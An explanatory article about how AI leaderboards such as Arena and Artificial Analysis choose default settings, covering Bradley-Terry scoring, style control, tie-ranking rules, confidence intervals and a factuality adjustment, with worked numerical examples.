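# Who chooses the default setting on an AI leaderboard, and why it matters

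## What does a leaderboard's default setting decide?

An AI leaderboard is a web page that ranks AI models, usually the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, by some measure of quality. Many leaderboards let visitors change the view, for instance by filtering for one subject, sorting by price or switching a statistical adjustment on or off. The default setting determines the ranking visitors see if they change nothing. Whoever runs the page chooses the default, and a different choice can put a different model at the top.

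Two rankings can differ widely, as they did in one week of November 2026. Arena, a public site called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena until early 2026, ranks models by its users' votes. On the text list that Arena (2026) published on 22 November, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Carbon was first and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth. Artificial Analysis is a company that runs models through a set of tests and combines the results into one score, the Intelligence Index. On 18 November, Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) placed Google's newest model third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November, ranked Fable 5.2 first and Astra second.

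| Model | Arena text list, 22 November | Intelligence Index, 17–18 November |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1st (1,527) | 60 points, one behind Neon |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3rd (1,512) | 3rd (61 points) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5th (1,507) | 59 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8th (1,502) | 1st |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | not in the first 15 | 2nd |

The two rankings measure different things, and neither is a mistake. Arena's text list appears under the question "Which model is the best at everyday chat?" and ranks 427 models using 9.2 million votes. The Intelligence Index covers much harder work. According to Artificial Analysis's published methodology, version 5.0.1 combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge). The tasks include business projects with thousands of source files, changes to open-source software and physics problems. A model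 can lead on these tasks and still write chat answers that people like slightly less than a rival's. Both organisations ran Fable 5.2 at its maximum reasoning effort, so the gap doesn't come from different effort settings.

### Votes and test scores

The two organisations represent the two main kinds of leaderboard. One kind ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers, and the other ranks them by scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a marking scheme.

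Arena calls each comparison a battle. According to its *FAQ*, a user types a request and gets answers from two models whose names are hidden. The site reveals the names only after the user votes for the better answer, and it does not count votes cast after that. Arena also lets people choose two models by name and compare them, but it leaves those votes out of the ranking because a voter who knows the names may be voting for a brand.

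Arena can also change which votes it counts. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), in May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had turned into battles between two randomly chosen models. It had been converting 10% of such chats. These battles include the earlier conversation and lean towards longer queries, harder prompts and coding. So the meaning of "everyday chat" on Arena shifted a little that month, though the question at the top of a list like this doesn't reflect the change.

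In a benchmark, the evaluator gives every model the same tasks under the same conditions and marks the results, for example by running software tests or having another AI model check the answer. This works well for questions that have a right answer, but less well for open-ended writing. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* explains that this is why other leaderboards turned to head-to-head votes from a crowd.

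In practice the two kinds overlap. AA-Briefcase, the largest test in the Intelligence Index's knowledge-work category, counts for 15% of the whole index, and part of its score comes from pairwise comparisons. The voters are AI models, drawn from a panel of three models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

### From votes to a score

Nine million votes are not yet a ranking. Most pairs of models have met only a few times, or never, and some models have faced stronger opponents than others, so a plain win percentage would mislead. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model for paired comparisons. It assigns every model one number for strength, and assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their two numbers. On the scale Arena uses, the formula is:

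P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Here R_A and R_B are the Arena scores of models A and B. Equal scores give each model a 50% chance of winning. A 400-point lead gives odds of ten to one, or about a 91% chance. A computer finds the scores that make the votes people cast most probable. Two models that have never been matched against each other can still get comparable scores through the opponents they share. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 100 to every score would not change any prediction.

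On 22 November Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,527 points and the runner-up, Gemini 4 Argon, had 1,520. With a 7-point lead, the power of ten in the formula is 10^(−7/400), or about 0.960, and 1 / (1 + 0.960) is about 0.510. Carbon should therefore win about 51 of every 100 decided battles against Argon. Against eighth-placed Fable 5.2, which was 25 points behind, it should win about 54 in 100. A casual user would notice the gap only with a much lower-ranked model, such as IBM's small Granite 4.1 8B, which had 1,305 points and against which Carbon should win about 78 times in 100.

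Using Bradley-Terry is itself a choice. Until December 2023, Arena ranked models by Elo, the chess rating system, which changes a player's rating after each game by an amount that depends on its settings. Roland Daynauth, Lingjia Tang, Jason Mars and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared four ranking methods on two sets of crowdsourced votes, one of them from Arena. They applied each method to part of the votes and checked how well its ranking matched win rates in the rest. Michigan Engineering reports that the methods could give different results from the same votes. Elo depended heavily on its settings. Bradley-Terry has no such settings, but it was accurate only when every model had a similar number of comparisons, and with uneven numbers it could overrate a new model. Glicko, a rating system from e-sports, performed best in that case. This weakness in Bradley-Terry matters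 on a site like Arena because new models keep arriving. Its text list grew from 422 models to 427 in the four days to 22 November.

### When first place is a tie

Every Arena score is an estimate from a sample of votes, and another sample would have given a slightly different number. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range around the estimate. If Arena repeatedly collected new sets of votes and calculated a 95% interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the model's true strength. More votes make the interval narrower.

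Confirming a small lead takes many votes. Measuring a win rate near 50% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 9,600 votes between the same two models. One percentage point is worth about 7 Arena points, so even after that many votes, a measured lead of 7 points would be compatible with a true lead anywhere from zero to 14. Arena does not need that many direct battles between Carbon and Argon, because battles against shared opponents also help measure the gap between them. But using only those battles, each model would need roughly 19,000 against evenly matched opponents whose own scores were already well known. For comparison, the vote count for the entire text list rose by about 50,000 between 18 and 22 November.

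Two models are statistically tied when the votes cannot rule out that the runner-up is as strong as the leader. Readers often check for a tie by seeing whether the two models' intervals overlap, but this test is slightly too cautious. If each score has a margin of error of 5 points, the intervals overlap whenever the lead is less than 10 points. The margin of error on the difference between the scores is only about 7 points, so a lead of 8 is probably real even though the intervals overlap.

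Fable 5.2's eighth place is less certain than it sounds. On 22 November, the models ranked fifth to tenth had 1,507, 1,504, 1,503, 1,502, 1,502 and 1,501 points. The formula gives the fifth a 50.9% chance of beating the tenth. The order within that group could easily change with another week of votes, and it shouldn't matter to anyone choosing a chatbot.

Benchmark scores have the same problem for a different reason, which is that each test uses only a sample of questions. The physics test in the Intelligence Index has 40 problems and a weight of 10%. If those 40 are treated as a random sample of similar problems, a model's result could be off by as much as 15 percentage points in either direction, or 1.5 points on the whole index. Comparisons between models are more precise because all of them face the same 40 problems. Even so, Neon's one-point lead over Carbon is small. On its home page,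 Artificial Analysis prints 95% intervals with its image and video rankings, which are based on votes.

### The choices inside a default

A leaderboard's operator must make at least six decisions to turn raw votes or test results into the list that visitors see.

A leaderboard's default setting decides, among other things, whether the scores are adjusted. Arena can estimate how much an answer's length and formatting sway voters and remove that effect, an adjustment known as style control. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and it made the unadjusted ranking the default for its search leaderboard while it studied the difference.

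The operator also chooses which category comes first. In August 2026, the home page of Artificial Analysis opened with the Intelligence Index, followed by speed and cost. The company publishes a separate index for coding agents, which are models that write and run software through a purpose-built tool. In mid-November, Neon scored 59 points on that index and Fable 5.2 scored 58. If the home page had led with coding agents, Neon would have appeared just ahead of Fable 5.2, which beat it on the Intelligence Index.

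The next setting is the aggregation rule, the formula that combines results on several tests, or from many voters, into one ranking. On 4 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first and GPT-6 Astra second. It then replaced one test in its index with a newer edition and added another. Its announcement of the new version, 4.3, showed the two models tied at 53, at least in whole numbers.

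The default setting also determines which versions of a model appear. Most current models come with several levels of reasoning effort, and a list can include one level or all of them. Arena's list of 22 November has Claude Opus 4.6 twice, seventh at high effort and thirteenth without that label. It has Gemini 4 Neon at extra-high effort with 1,512 points, whereas the list of 18 November (Arena, 2026) had it at high effort with 1,518. New votes could explain the drop as easily as the change of setting. Limiting which entries appear can greatly change the top of the table. Anthropic held eight of the first fifteen places on 22 November. With only one entry per developer, the top three would have been Gemini 4 Carbon, Meta's Muse Wonder and Claude Opus 5.5, and Fable 5.2 would not have been on the list.

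A leaderboard also needs a rule for ties. On 22 November, Neon and Muse Wonder both had 1,512 points, and Arena ranked them third and fourth. Fable 5.2 and its predecessor, Fable 5.1, both had 1,502 and came eighth and ninth. The order was presumably based on decimals that the page doesn't show. A leaderboard could just as well give the same rank to models with equal scores, or to all models whose scores are too close to separate reliably from the votes. Several companies could then advertise the same place.

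The last choice is the sort order. Arena sorts by score, but its table also lists prices. If a visitor sorted the first fifteen models from cheapest to most expensive, Gemini 3.8 Flash would rise from eleventh to first, at $3 per million tokens (the word fragments that developers bill by), and Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 would tie for last at $40. Sorting by price may well be more useful for a business that sends millions of routine requests.

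A leaderboard needs a default because the page must show something first. Alphabetical order would also be a default, though a fairly useless one. An operator could refuse to show any ranking until visitors said what mattered to them, but it would still have to decide which options to offer and in what order. There is also no neutral formula for the ranking. "There's no single right answer," Tang said of the ranking methods that the Michigan group had compared. Artificial Analysis is confident that its index is a more useful overall comparison of language models than any other existing metric, but acknowledges that the index may not suit every use.

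## How does adjusting for style work, and how far does it move the ranking?

People who vote on chatbot answers tend to prefer longer ones and ones with headings, bold text and lists. A ranking made from their votes therefore rewards a model partly for how its answers look, and style control corrects for this. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced the adjustment on Chatbot Arena in August 2024. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site at the time, wanted to explain why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked very high, and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than people's experience with them suggested.

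### Two regressions

The ordinary Arena score comes from a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a set of inputs. Here the inputs are the two models in a battle, and the outcome is whether the left-hand one won. In symbols:

β̂ = argmin over β of (1/n) Σᵢ L(σ(Xᵢ · β), Yᵢ)

- n is the number of battles, i numbers them from 1 to n, and Σᵢ means adding up over all of them.
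- Xᵢ has one entry for every model on the site: 1 for the model on the left of the screen, −1 for the one on the right and 0 for the rest.
- Yᵢ is 1 if the left-hand model won and 0 if it lost.
- β is a list of strengths, one per model, so Xᵢ · β is simply the left-hand model's strength minus the right-hand model's.
- σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns that difference into a probability that the left-hand model wins.
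- L is a penalty for poor predictions. It is small when the predicted probability was close to what happened and large when the prediction was confidently wrong.
- "argmin" means that a computer looks for the β with the smallest average penalty, and β̂ is the β it finds.

This is the Bradley-Terry model in different units. Multiplying a difference in β by about 174 (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10) gives the difference in Arena points. LMSYS also gave battles different weights, because some models appear in many more of them than others.

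Style control keeps all of this and adds one term:

β̂, γ̂ = argmin over β and γ of (1/n) Σᵢ L(σ(Xᵢ · β + Zᵢ · γ), Yᵢ)

Zᵢ records how the two answers in battle i differ in style. γ has one coefficient for each style feature, and a bigger coefficient means the feature sways votes more. LMSYS used four features: the length of the answer in tokens and the number of headers, bold passages and lists in it. For each feature, it subtracted the right-hand answer's count from the left-hand answer's and divided the difference by the sum of the two counts. It then rescaled the results to make the four coefficients comparable. The published ranking uses only β.

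The regression can separate β from γ because no model always writes at the same length. Two models meet on many different prompts, and the usually wordy one is sometimes brief. If it wins less often when it is brief, the length coefficient goes up. If a model's answers were always exactly twice as long as everyone else's, it would be impossible to tell from its votes alone whether people liked its content or its length.

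### An example with invented numbers

Suppose model A always writes 600 tokens, model B always writes 300, and A wins 60% of their battles. These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out formatting and the rescaling step. The length feature is (600 − 300) / (600 + 300) = 1/3. A wins 1.5 battles for every loss, so its log-odds of winning, the natural logarithm of 1.5, are about 0.405. In the regression, the log-odds equal A's lead in strength plus the length coefficient times 1/3. The coefficient comes from votes on the other models.

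| Length coefficient | Share of the log-odds due to length | A's remaining lead in log-odds | A's expected wins at equal length | A's lead in Arena points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no adjustment) | 0 | 0.405 | 60% | 70 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.205 | 55% | 36 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.095 | 48% | −16 |

With a coefficient of 0.6, A stays ahead but loses about half its lead. B overtakes A once the coefficient passes about 1.22, so B leads at 1.5. The models' answers and the votes on A and B are the same in every row, so A's adjusted rank depends on how much voters liked length in battles between other models. Style control lowers A's score here only because voters on average preferred longer answers. If they had preferred shorter ones, the coefficient would be negative and the adjustment would help A.

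Adding a nuisance variable to a regression is a standard statistical technique, and LMSYS credited *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, by Yann Dubois and colleagues, with applying it to language models earlier. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which an AI model, instead of a crowd, picks the better of two answers, and AI judges also tend to favor long answers. The paper's length feature is tanh(d/s), where d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation (the typical spread) of such differences, and tanh is a function that levels off at 1 and −1. Once one answer is much longer than the other, making it even longer hardly changes the adjustment.

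LMSYS chose to measure the length gap between two answers as a proportion of their combined length. A gap of 20 tokens counts for 1/3 when the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but only about 0.02 when they have 520 and 500. AlpacaEval's formula treats those two gaps as equal. The choice is fairly technical, but it affects which models' leads shrink, and neither option is obviously correct.

### The ranking of August 2024

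Length swayed Arena's voters far more than formatting did. When LMSYS included all four features in the regression, the coefficient was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. (These features were rescaled, so their coefficients aren't comparable with the 0.6 and 1.5 above.) If LMSYS rescaled in the usual way, by dividing by the standard deviation, then between two equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of the time. An answer that exceeded its rival by one standard deviation in lists would win just under 51% of the time.

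When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Much of voters' apparent preference for lists is evidently a preference for long answers, which tend to contain more lists.

The table gives the ranks of seven models before and after the adjustment. Several models could share a rank.

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
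| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

First place didn't change, but five models that had tied for sixth ended up anywhere from fourth to eighteenth after the adjustment. Claude 3 Opus started ten places below GPT-4o mini and finished one place above it. Presentation therefore explains at least part of both of LMSYS's puzzles, since it had helped GPT-4o mini and held Claude back. LMSYS also lists Meta's Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose "substantially", though its table shows the model in sixth place before and after.

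On hard prompts, a category of more demanding requests, adjusting for style moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from second place to a tie for first with ChatGPT-4o. GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh, and Grok-2 mini, a small model from xAI, fell from fifth to thirteenth.

Length had by far the largest coefficient, but adjusting for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus eight places, while adjusting for length alone moved it two. How far a model moves depends on voters' taste and on how unusual the model's style is. These adjustments don't fully separate the effects of length and formatting, because formatting picks up some of the effect of length when the regression leaves out length.

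### Tone, waiting time and newer models

In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, widened the definition of style to include emojis and tone. They had a Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sort answers into five tones from very negative to very positive, and added the results to the regression. With all the style controls included, xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose. Those shifts come from adjusting for length, formatting and tone together, so they can't all be due to cheerfulness.

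Tone mattered about as much as headers. The coefficients were 0.029 for a very positive tone, −0.026 for a neutral one and −0.043 for a negative one, compared with 0.238 for length. Emojis had almost no effect (−0.004). Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time, but these raw win rates probably overstate the effect of tone itself because they aren't adjusted for answer length or for which model wrote the answer.

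Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) offers a check from outside Arena. Scale AI, a data company, launched its own vote-based ranking in September 2025. People chat with a model of their choice in Scale's app, which occasionally shows them two unnamed answers, one from that model and one from a challenger. Like Arena, Scale uses a Bradley-Terry model with style terms, but it chose different terms: the differences in token count, number of formatting elements and loading time.

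Scale's voters also preferred longer answers. An answer 2,000 tokens (very roughly 1,500 words) longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Without adjustment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was alone in first place. After adjustment for all three style terms, it fell to fourth, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first.

Scale ranks a model below a rival only when the rival's confidence interval lies wholly above its own, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's original lead and GPT-5 Chat's lead over it after the adjustment were both statistically clear. In the adjusted list, GPT-5 Chat had 1,113 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 1,060, so GPT-5 Chat should win about 58% of their battles when style is equal. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell mainly because of length. Gemini's models wrote the longest answers in the test, and adjusting for length alone also put Gemini 2.5 Pro fourth, while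 adjusting for formatting alone left it first.

The other two terms show how much the ranking depends on what an operator counts as style. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often returned plain text where other models returned formatted text, and Scale displayed it unchanged. Adjusting for formatting alone lifted o3 from ninth to fifth. That seems fair, since the missing formatting had little to do with how well o3 could answer a question.

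Loading time is harder to adjust for fairly. Scale found that people preferred answers that took longer to appear, and guessed that they took the wait as a sign of careful thought. Adjusting for loading time alone dropped Claude Opus 4.1's thinking mode, which works through a problem before answering, from second to seventh. But Scale also found that thinking modes do better on difficult prompts. Some of the wait is time the model spends getting the answer right, so adjusting for it can also take away credit for a better answer.

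Voters' style preferences don't seem to have been fading. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* covered votes from April to July 2025 and found the style coefficients fairly stable over time. LMArena later released its ranking code as *Arena-Rank*, with an example that fits 140,000 votes from that period without style terms. Gemini 2.5 Pro also ranks first in that example, 31 points ahead of the best model from another company. The package includes the style terms, so anyone can run both versions on the same votes.

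### How much it could matter in 2026

All of these measurements are of models that newer ones have overtaken. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was 95th on Arena's text list of 22 November 2026. Arena has released the history of its lists as a public dataset, with adjusted and unadjusted versions for text, vision, search and document questions. This dataset could be used to measure the gap among current models, which is still unknown.

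The top scores are so close, though, that even a modest style adjustment could change which model ranks first. Under the earlier rescaling assumption, LMSYS's length coefficient of 0.249 equals about 43 Arena points for each standard deviation of extra length. The top ten models on the November list are within 26 points of one another, and Gemini 4 Carbon leads by 7. If voters still favor length about as strongly as they did in 2024, a model could gain those 7 points by writing answers that are on average a sixth of a standard deviation longer than its opponents'.

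### Is style a bias?

In May 2026 Arena used the same technique to correct for two other influences it had noticed in the votes from converted one-model chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured a model from the same company as the one that had written the earlier answers in the conversation. Arena added a term to the regression for each. The correction for position seems hard to object to, because the side of the screen an answer appears on isn't a reason to choose a chatbot.

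Style is different because chatbot users get headings, length and tone along with the facts, and good layout makes a long answer easier to use. LMSYS acknowledged this when it introduced style control, writing that "it's not just what you say, but how you say it". It also acknowledged that what counts as a confounder (an outside factor that distorts a comparison) is partly a matter of interpretation.

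Sometimes users ask for a particular style. Chen and colleagues found that very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time, which they attribute to people asking chatbots to roast them. A model that responds with a savage joke has done what the user wanted, but an adjustment for tone would discount part of that success.

There is also a good case for adjusting for style. Voters often can't check whether an answer is right, and a long, tidy answer looks thorough whether or not it is. A user can get a short, plain-text answer by asking for one, but can't make a model know more that way. When a company builds a model into its software, another program may read the output, and bold text is then useless or a nuisance. Scale AI adds that training can make the problem worse. Developers train chatbots partly with automatic judges, which tend to rate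 long and heavily formatted text more highly, as people do, and this leads some models to overproduce it.

The choice between the adjusted and unadjusted rankings depends on what the ranking is for. The unadjusted list is probably the better guide for someone who wants a chat app and roughly shares the average voter's tastes. The adjusted one suits someone who will set the style themselves or doesn't care about it. Neither helps much if a reader's tastes differ sharply from the crowd's, because the regression has only one length coefficient for everyone. It also treats a numbered list in a recipe, where it belongs, the same as one in a letter of condolence.

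The strongest claim about style comes from Liu (2026), who wrote on a personal blog that the top of Chatbot Arena "has become a beauty pageant". Liu took the 98,000 usable battles from a public set of 140,000 and predicted the winners using only eleven surface features, such as word count, bold text, number of paragraphs and a score for flattery. Given a random winning answer and a random losing answer, Liu's method gave the winner the higher score 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Flattery made no measurable difference.

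Better models may simply write longer answers, so Liu looked separately at battles between models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other. Liu could still predict the winner from style 58.5% of the time, but from the models' identities only 53% of the time. Liu concluded that formatting decides the winner when models are evenly matched.

That claim goes further than the data support. Liu chose these battles because the two models had nearly equal records, so knowing which model wrote an answer was bound to be of little use in predicting the result. The comparison also leaves out the most important factor, the quality of each answer. A model that usually ties with its rival will still give the better answer on some prompts, and that answer may well be the longer one. Liu does show that style is associated with votes even between closely matched models, since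 style predicted the winner 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Style is far from deciding every vote, but its effect is large enough to matter on a leaderboard where a 7-point lead is worth one percentage point in expected win rate.

### When longer answers are also better

Answer lengths were not assigned at random, and a model's answer may be longer because it has more content. LMSYS acknowledged this when it published the method, using the example of a reasoning question on which one answer sets out the steps. The steps make the answer longer and also more likely to be right. A voter who prefers it for being right still pushes up the length coefficient, and the adjustment then takes away the model's credit for being right.

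The regression deals with part of this problem. If strong models generally write longer answers than weak ones, each model's strength in β can absorb the difference. Liu's figures suggest that this overlap is large, since the coefficient for word count fell by 76% when the analysis was limited to closely matched models. But the regression can't separate length from quality when a single model's longer answers are also its better ones.

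Suppose that in the invented example the regression again finds a length coefficient of 0.6, but half of it reflects better content and only half a taste for length. The fair deduction from A's lead is then 0.1 in log-odds instead of 0.2, and A should win about 58% of battles at equal style. Style control gives 55% and the unadjusted list gives 60%, so both are off by 0.1 in log-odds, the unadjusted list in A's favour and the adjusted list in B's. If more than half of the coefficient reflected better content, the adjusted list would be less accurate than the unadjusted one.

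The adjustment can also correct too little. If a habit pleases voters but isn't among the features adjusted for, its effect stays in the score, as the effect of tone did before Chen and colleagues measured it. Scale AI acknowledges the same limitation in its own adjustment. A model's true standing may therefore lie outside the range between its two published ranks.

An experiment could settle some of this, and LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials. Formatting is fairly easy to test. A researcher would strip the headings and bold text from an answer, then show some voters the plain version and others the original. Since the words are the same, any difference in votes must come from the formatting. Length, the feature that moves the ranking most, is much harder to test this way, because cutting an answer from 600 tokens to 300 nearly always removes some of its content.

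## Who set the defaults on Arena, and how are they changed?

The people who run Arena choose its defaults. They introduced style control in August 2024 as an option beside the ordinary ranking, and within a year it was the default on the text list. Arena has since changed how it weights votes, handles ties and scores agents. It has publicly explained most of these changes, with the major exception of making style control the default.

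### From option to default

Arena first published its style-adjusted ranking as a second list. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang wrote that readers could now see the effects of style and content "individually". That is a reason to publish both rankings, but it doesn't settle which should be shown first.

When the site relaunched as LMArena on 27 May 2025, LMArena still described style control as a feature and did not mention a default. Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard*, an automated copy of the list from 25 June, has the unadjusted rank in its first column and the style-controlled rank in its second. This suggests that the switch came later, but the evidence is weak because LMArena kept its old site online and Cherry AI may have copied that one.

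The switch had almost certainly happened by 26 August, when Arena made the unadjusted ranking the default for search. That exception makes sense only if the adjusted ranking was the norm. Accrue's *Will Company I have the top AI model on September 30?* gives the terms of a betting contract from the following month, under which the winner depended on the text list "set to default (style control on)". LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, which tracks the scores, labels the adjusted list of 28 October 2026 as the default view, so the setting seems to have stayed on.

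There is no known announcement of the switch. Arena's public changelog begins on 14 July 2025 and has no entry for it, and no title in LMArena's blog index from spring to November 2025 mentions it. Arena may have announced it on X or Discord. The switch most likely happened between the relaunch and mid-July, but this estimate relies on Cherry AI's copy and assumes that Arena would have logged a later change.

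No stated reason for the switch has come to light either. The closest thing to one is in Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), a help page from about a year later, which describes style control as a response to the worry that people will choose an answer full of errors because it is well presented. That explains why the adjustment exists, and perhaps why Arena prefers it.

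The choice affected how some companies' models ranked. In Cherry AI's copy, a Google model ranked first under both settings, but the adjustment moved a DeepSeek model from third to sixth and an xAI model from third to seventh.

### What Arena has put on record

Arena has documented its later decisions much better, though not all in one place.

| Date | Decision | Where Arena published it |
|---|---|---|
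| 14 July 2025 | Stronger filters for repeated prompts and for prompts that try to reveal a model's name | Leaderboard changelog |
| 23 July 2025 | Reweighted battles and a faster way to calculate confidence intervals | Leaderboard changelog |
| 26 August 2025 | Unadjusted ranking as the default for search | Leaderboard changelog |
| 17 September 2025 | Removal of votes from users with anomalous voting patterns | Leaderboard changelog |
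| 14 November 2025 | A unique rank for every model | Blog |
| 12 May 2026 | Votes from converted one-model chats begin to count | Leaderboard changelog |
| 14 July 2026 | Optional factuality adjustment | Blog and product changelog |
| 30 September 2026 | New definition of the steerability score for agents | Leaderboard changelog |
| 12 October 2026 | New definition of the command-line score for agents | Leaderboard changelog |

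In July 2025, Arena reweighted battles to account for uneven numbers of votes. New models have few votes, and retired ones can't gain any more. Arena therefore weights each battle in inverse proportion to how often the two models have met. If one pair has met 1,000 times and another 100 times, each vote on the second pair counts ten times as much, so both pairs have equal total weight.

This reduces precision somewhat. If Arena were calculating a simple average, those 1,100 votes would give only as much precision as about 364 equally weighted ones, because half the result would depend on 100 votes. Arena acknowledged this loss and warned that wider confidence intervals would produce more ties.

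The most detailed entry, dated 12 May 2026, covers votes from converted one-model chats. Arena announced that it would gradually add the March-to-May votes over the following month, so developers had some warning that their older models' scores might shift. It also explained how it corrects for position and for the company behind the earlier answers.

A related effect had appeared on Arena the year before. The relaunched site let users ask a follow-up question after voting, and it gave the winning answer to the next two models as context. About 30% of the votes from April to July 2025 came from a second or later round. LMArena found that including those rounds lowered every Gemini model's score and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Gemini models did better when the earlier answer came from another Gemini model. A site redesign can therefore change the ranking even if the formula stays the same.

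The changes of autumn 2026 concern Agent Arena, a leaderboard that scores how models behave while they carry out real tasks. One of its scores had measured how many turns a model took to recover after a failed command in bash, a language for controlling a computer by typed instructions. Under that score, an agent that failed once in 100 commands and needed three turns to recover would have scored worse than one that failed 20 times but fixed each failure on the next turn, although the first is more reliable. Since 12 October Arena has counted failures per command instead, which favours the first agent.

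Arena also replaced its fixed rules for spotting a failed command with an AI judge, because the rules had flagged some correct tests as failures and missed some real errors. It reported that many models changed position. On 30 September it had made a similar repair to its steerability score, which had given credit only when a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that made no mistakes received no credit.

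### From a shared first place to a single winner

Until November 2025, a model's rank on Arena was one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lay entirely above its own. Several models could therefore be first. On 14 November LMArena announced a new method, which replaced that rank with two figures. The raw rank is a model's position by score, with no ties. The rank spread gives the best and worst positions it could have, given everyone's intervals:

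best rank = 1 + the number of other models whose lower limit is above this model's upper limit

worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit

Here is an example with three invented models.

| Model | Score | 95% interval | Old rank | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,500 | 1,494–1,506 | 1 | 1 | 1–3 |
| B | 1,497 | 1,491–1,503 | 1 | 2 | 1–3 |
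| C | 1,490 | 1,482–1,498 | 1 | 3 | 1–3 |

All three intervals overlap, so under the old rule all three models rank first. Under the new rule, with the same votes and scores, only A ranks first, although its lead over B amounts to winning 50.4% of their battles.

Arena said the new format was easier to interpret and showed uncertainty more accurately, and it thanked community members for suggestions that led to the change. The old rule could produce odd rankings. In LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* from mid-October 2025, four text models shared first place: Gemini 2.5 Pro with 1,451 points, two Claude models with 1,446 and 1,445, and GPT-4.5 with 1,441. ChatGPT-4o was second with 1,440.

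ChatGPT-4o was one point behind GPT-4.5 but had nearly three times as many votes. Its interval was presumably narrower, so it didn't overlap with Gemini's, while GPT-4.5's wider interval did. The old rule could therefore rank a model higher because it had fewer votes. Raw ranks remove that problem, but that day they would also have made Google the only company in first place, which it shared with Anthropic and OpenAI under the old rule.

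The rank spread keeps the information about ties, but it needs careful reading. Arena counts two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is a looser test than overlapping intervals. Suppose C's score falls to 1,484 and its interval to 1,476–1,492, entirely below A's. A's rank spread is now 1–2 and C's is 2–3. Both include second place, so Arena still counts the models as tied, even though their intervals don't overlap.

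### The factuality setting

In July 2026 Arena added an adjustment for factual accuracy. Arena draws a random sample of battles and breaks each answer into separate claims. It keeps claims that someone could verify on the web, such as a statement about the default setting of a programming tool, and skips opinions. AI search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true, and Arena corrects their estimates using a set of claims whose accuracy is already known.

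Each sampled battle then gets a factual result as well as a vote:

y = σ((p_A − p_B) / T)

Here p_A and p_B are the average probabilities that the claims in answers A and B are true, and σ is the same function as in the style regression. Arena chose the constant T so that the factual results vary about as much as human votes do. If T were 0.1, an answer averaging 0.95 would get 0.82 of a win against one averaging 0.80.

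Arena fits one strength per model to both kinds of result. It looks for the strengths that minimise

(1 − w) × L_votes + w × L_facts + a small penalty on extreme strengths

where the two L terms measure how badly the strengths predict the votes and the factual results. The weight w is 25%. Arena's reason is that this is heavy enough to keep inaccurate models from the top while still respecting what people like. Users can't change it.

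An answer with no checkable claims ties with an answer whose claims are true overall, and beats one whose claims are false overall. When neither answer has a checkable claim, only the vote counts. Since p is an average, a short answer with one true claim also beats a long one in which nine out of ten claims are true. Arena admits that its fact-checking is "very pedantic" and relies on the votes to penalise models whose answers contain too little.

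To launch the setting, Arena labelled more than 2 million claims from about 130,000 text battles and 40,000 search battles. About 87% of the claims in text answers were true. As Arena increased the weight on facts, OpenAI's models and the Grok models generally held steady or rose, while Anthropic's and Google's held steady or fell. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 dropped sharply. Switching the setting on by default could therefore help some companies at the expense of others, but newer models lead the list now, so these results don't show how today's top ten would change.

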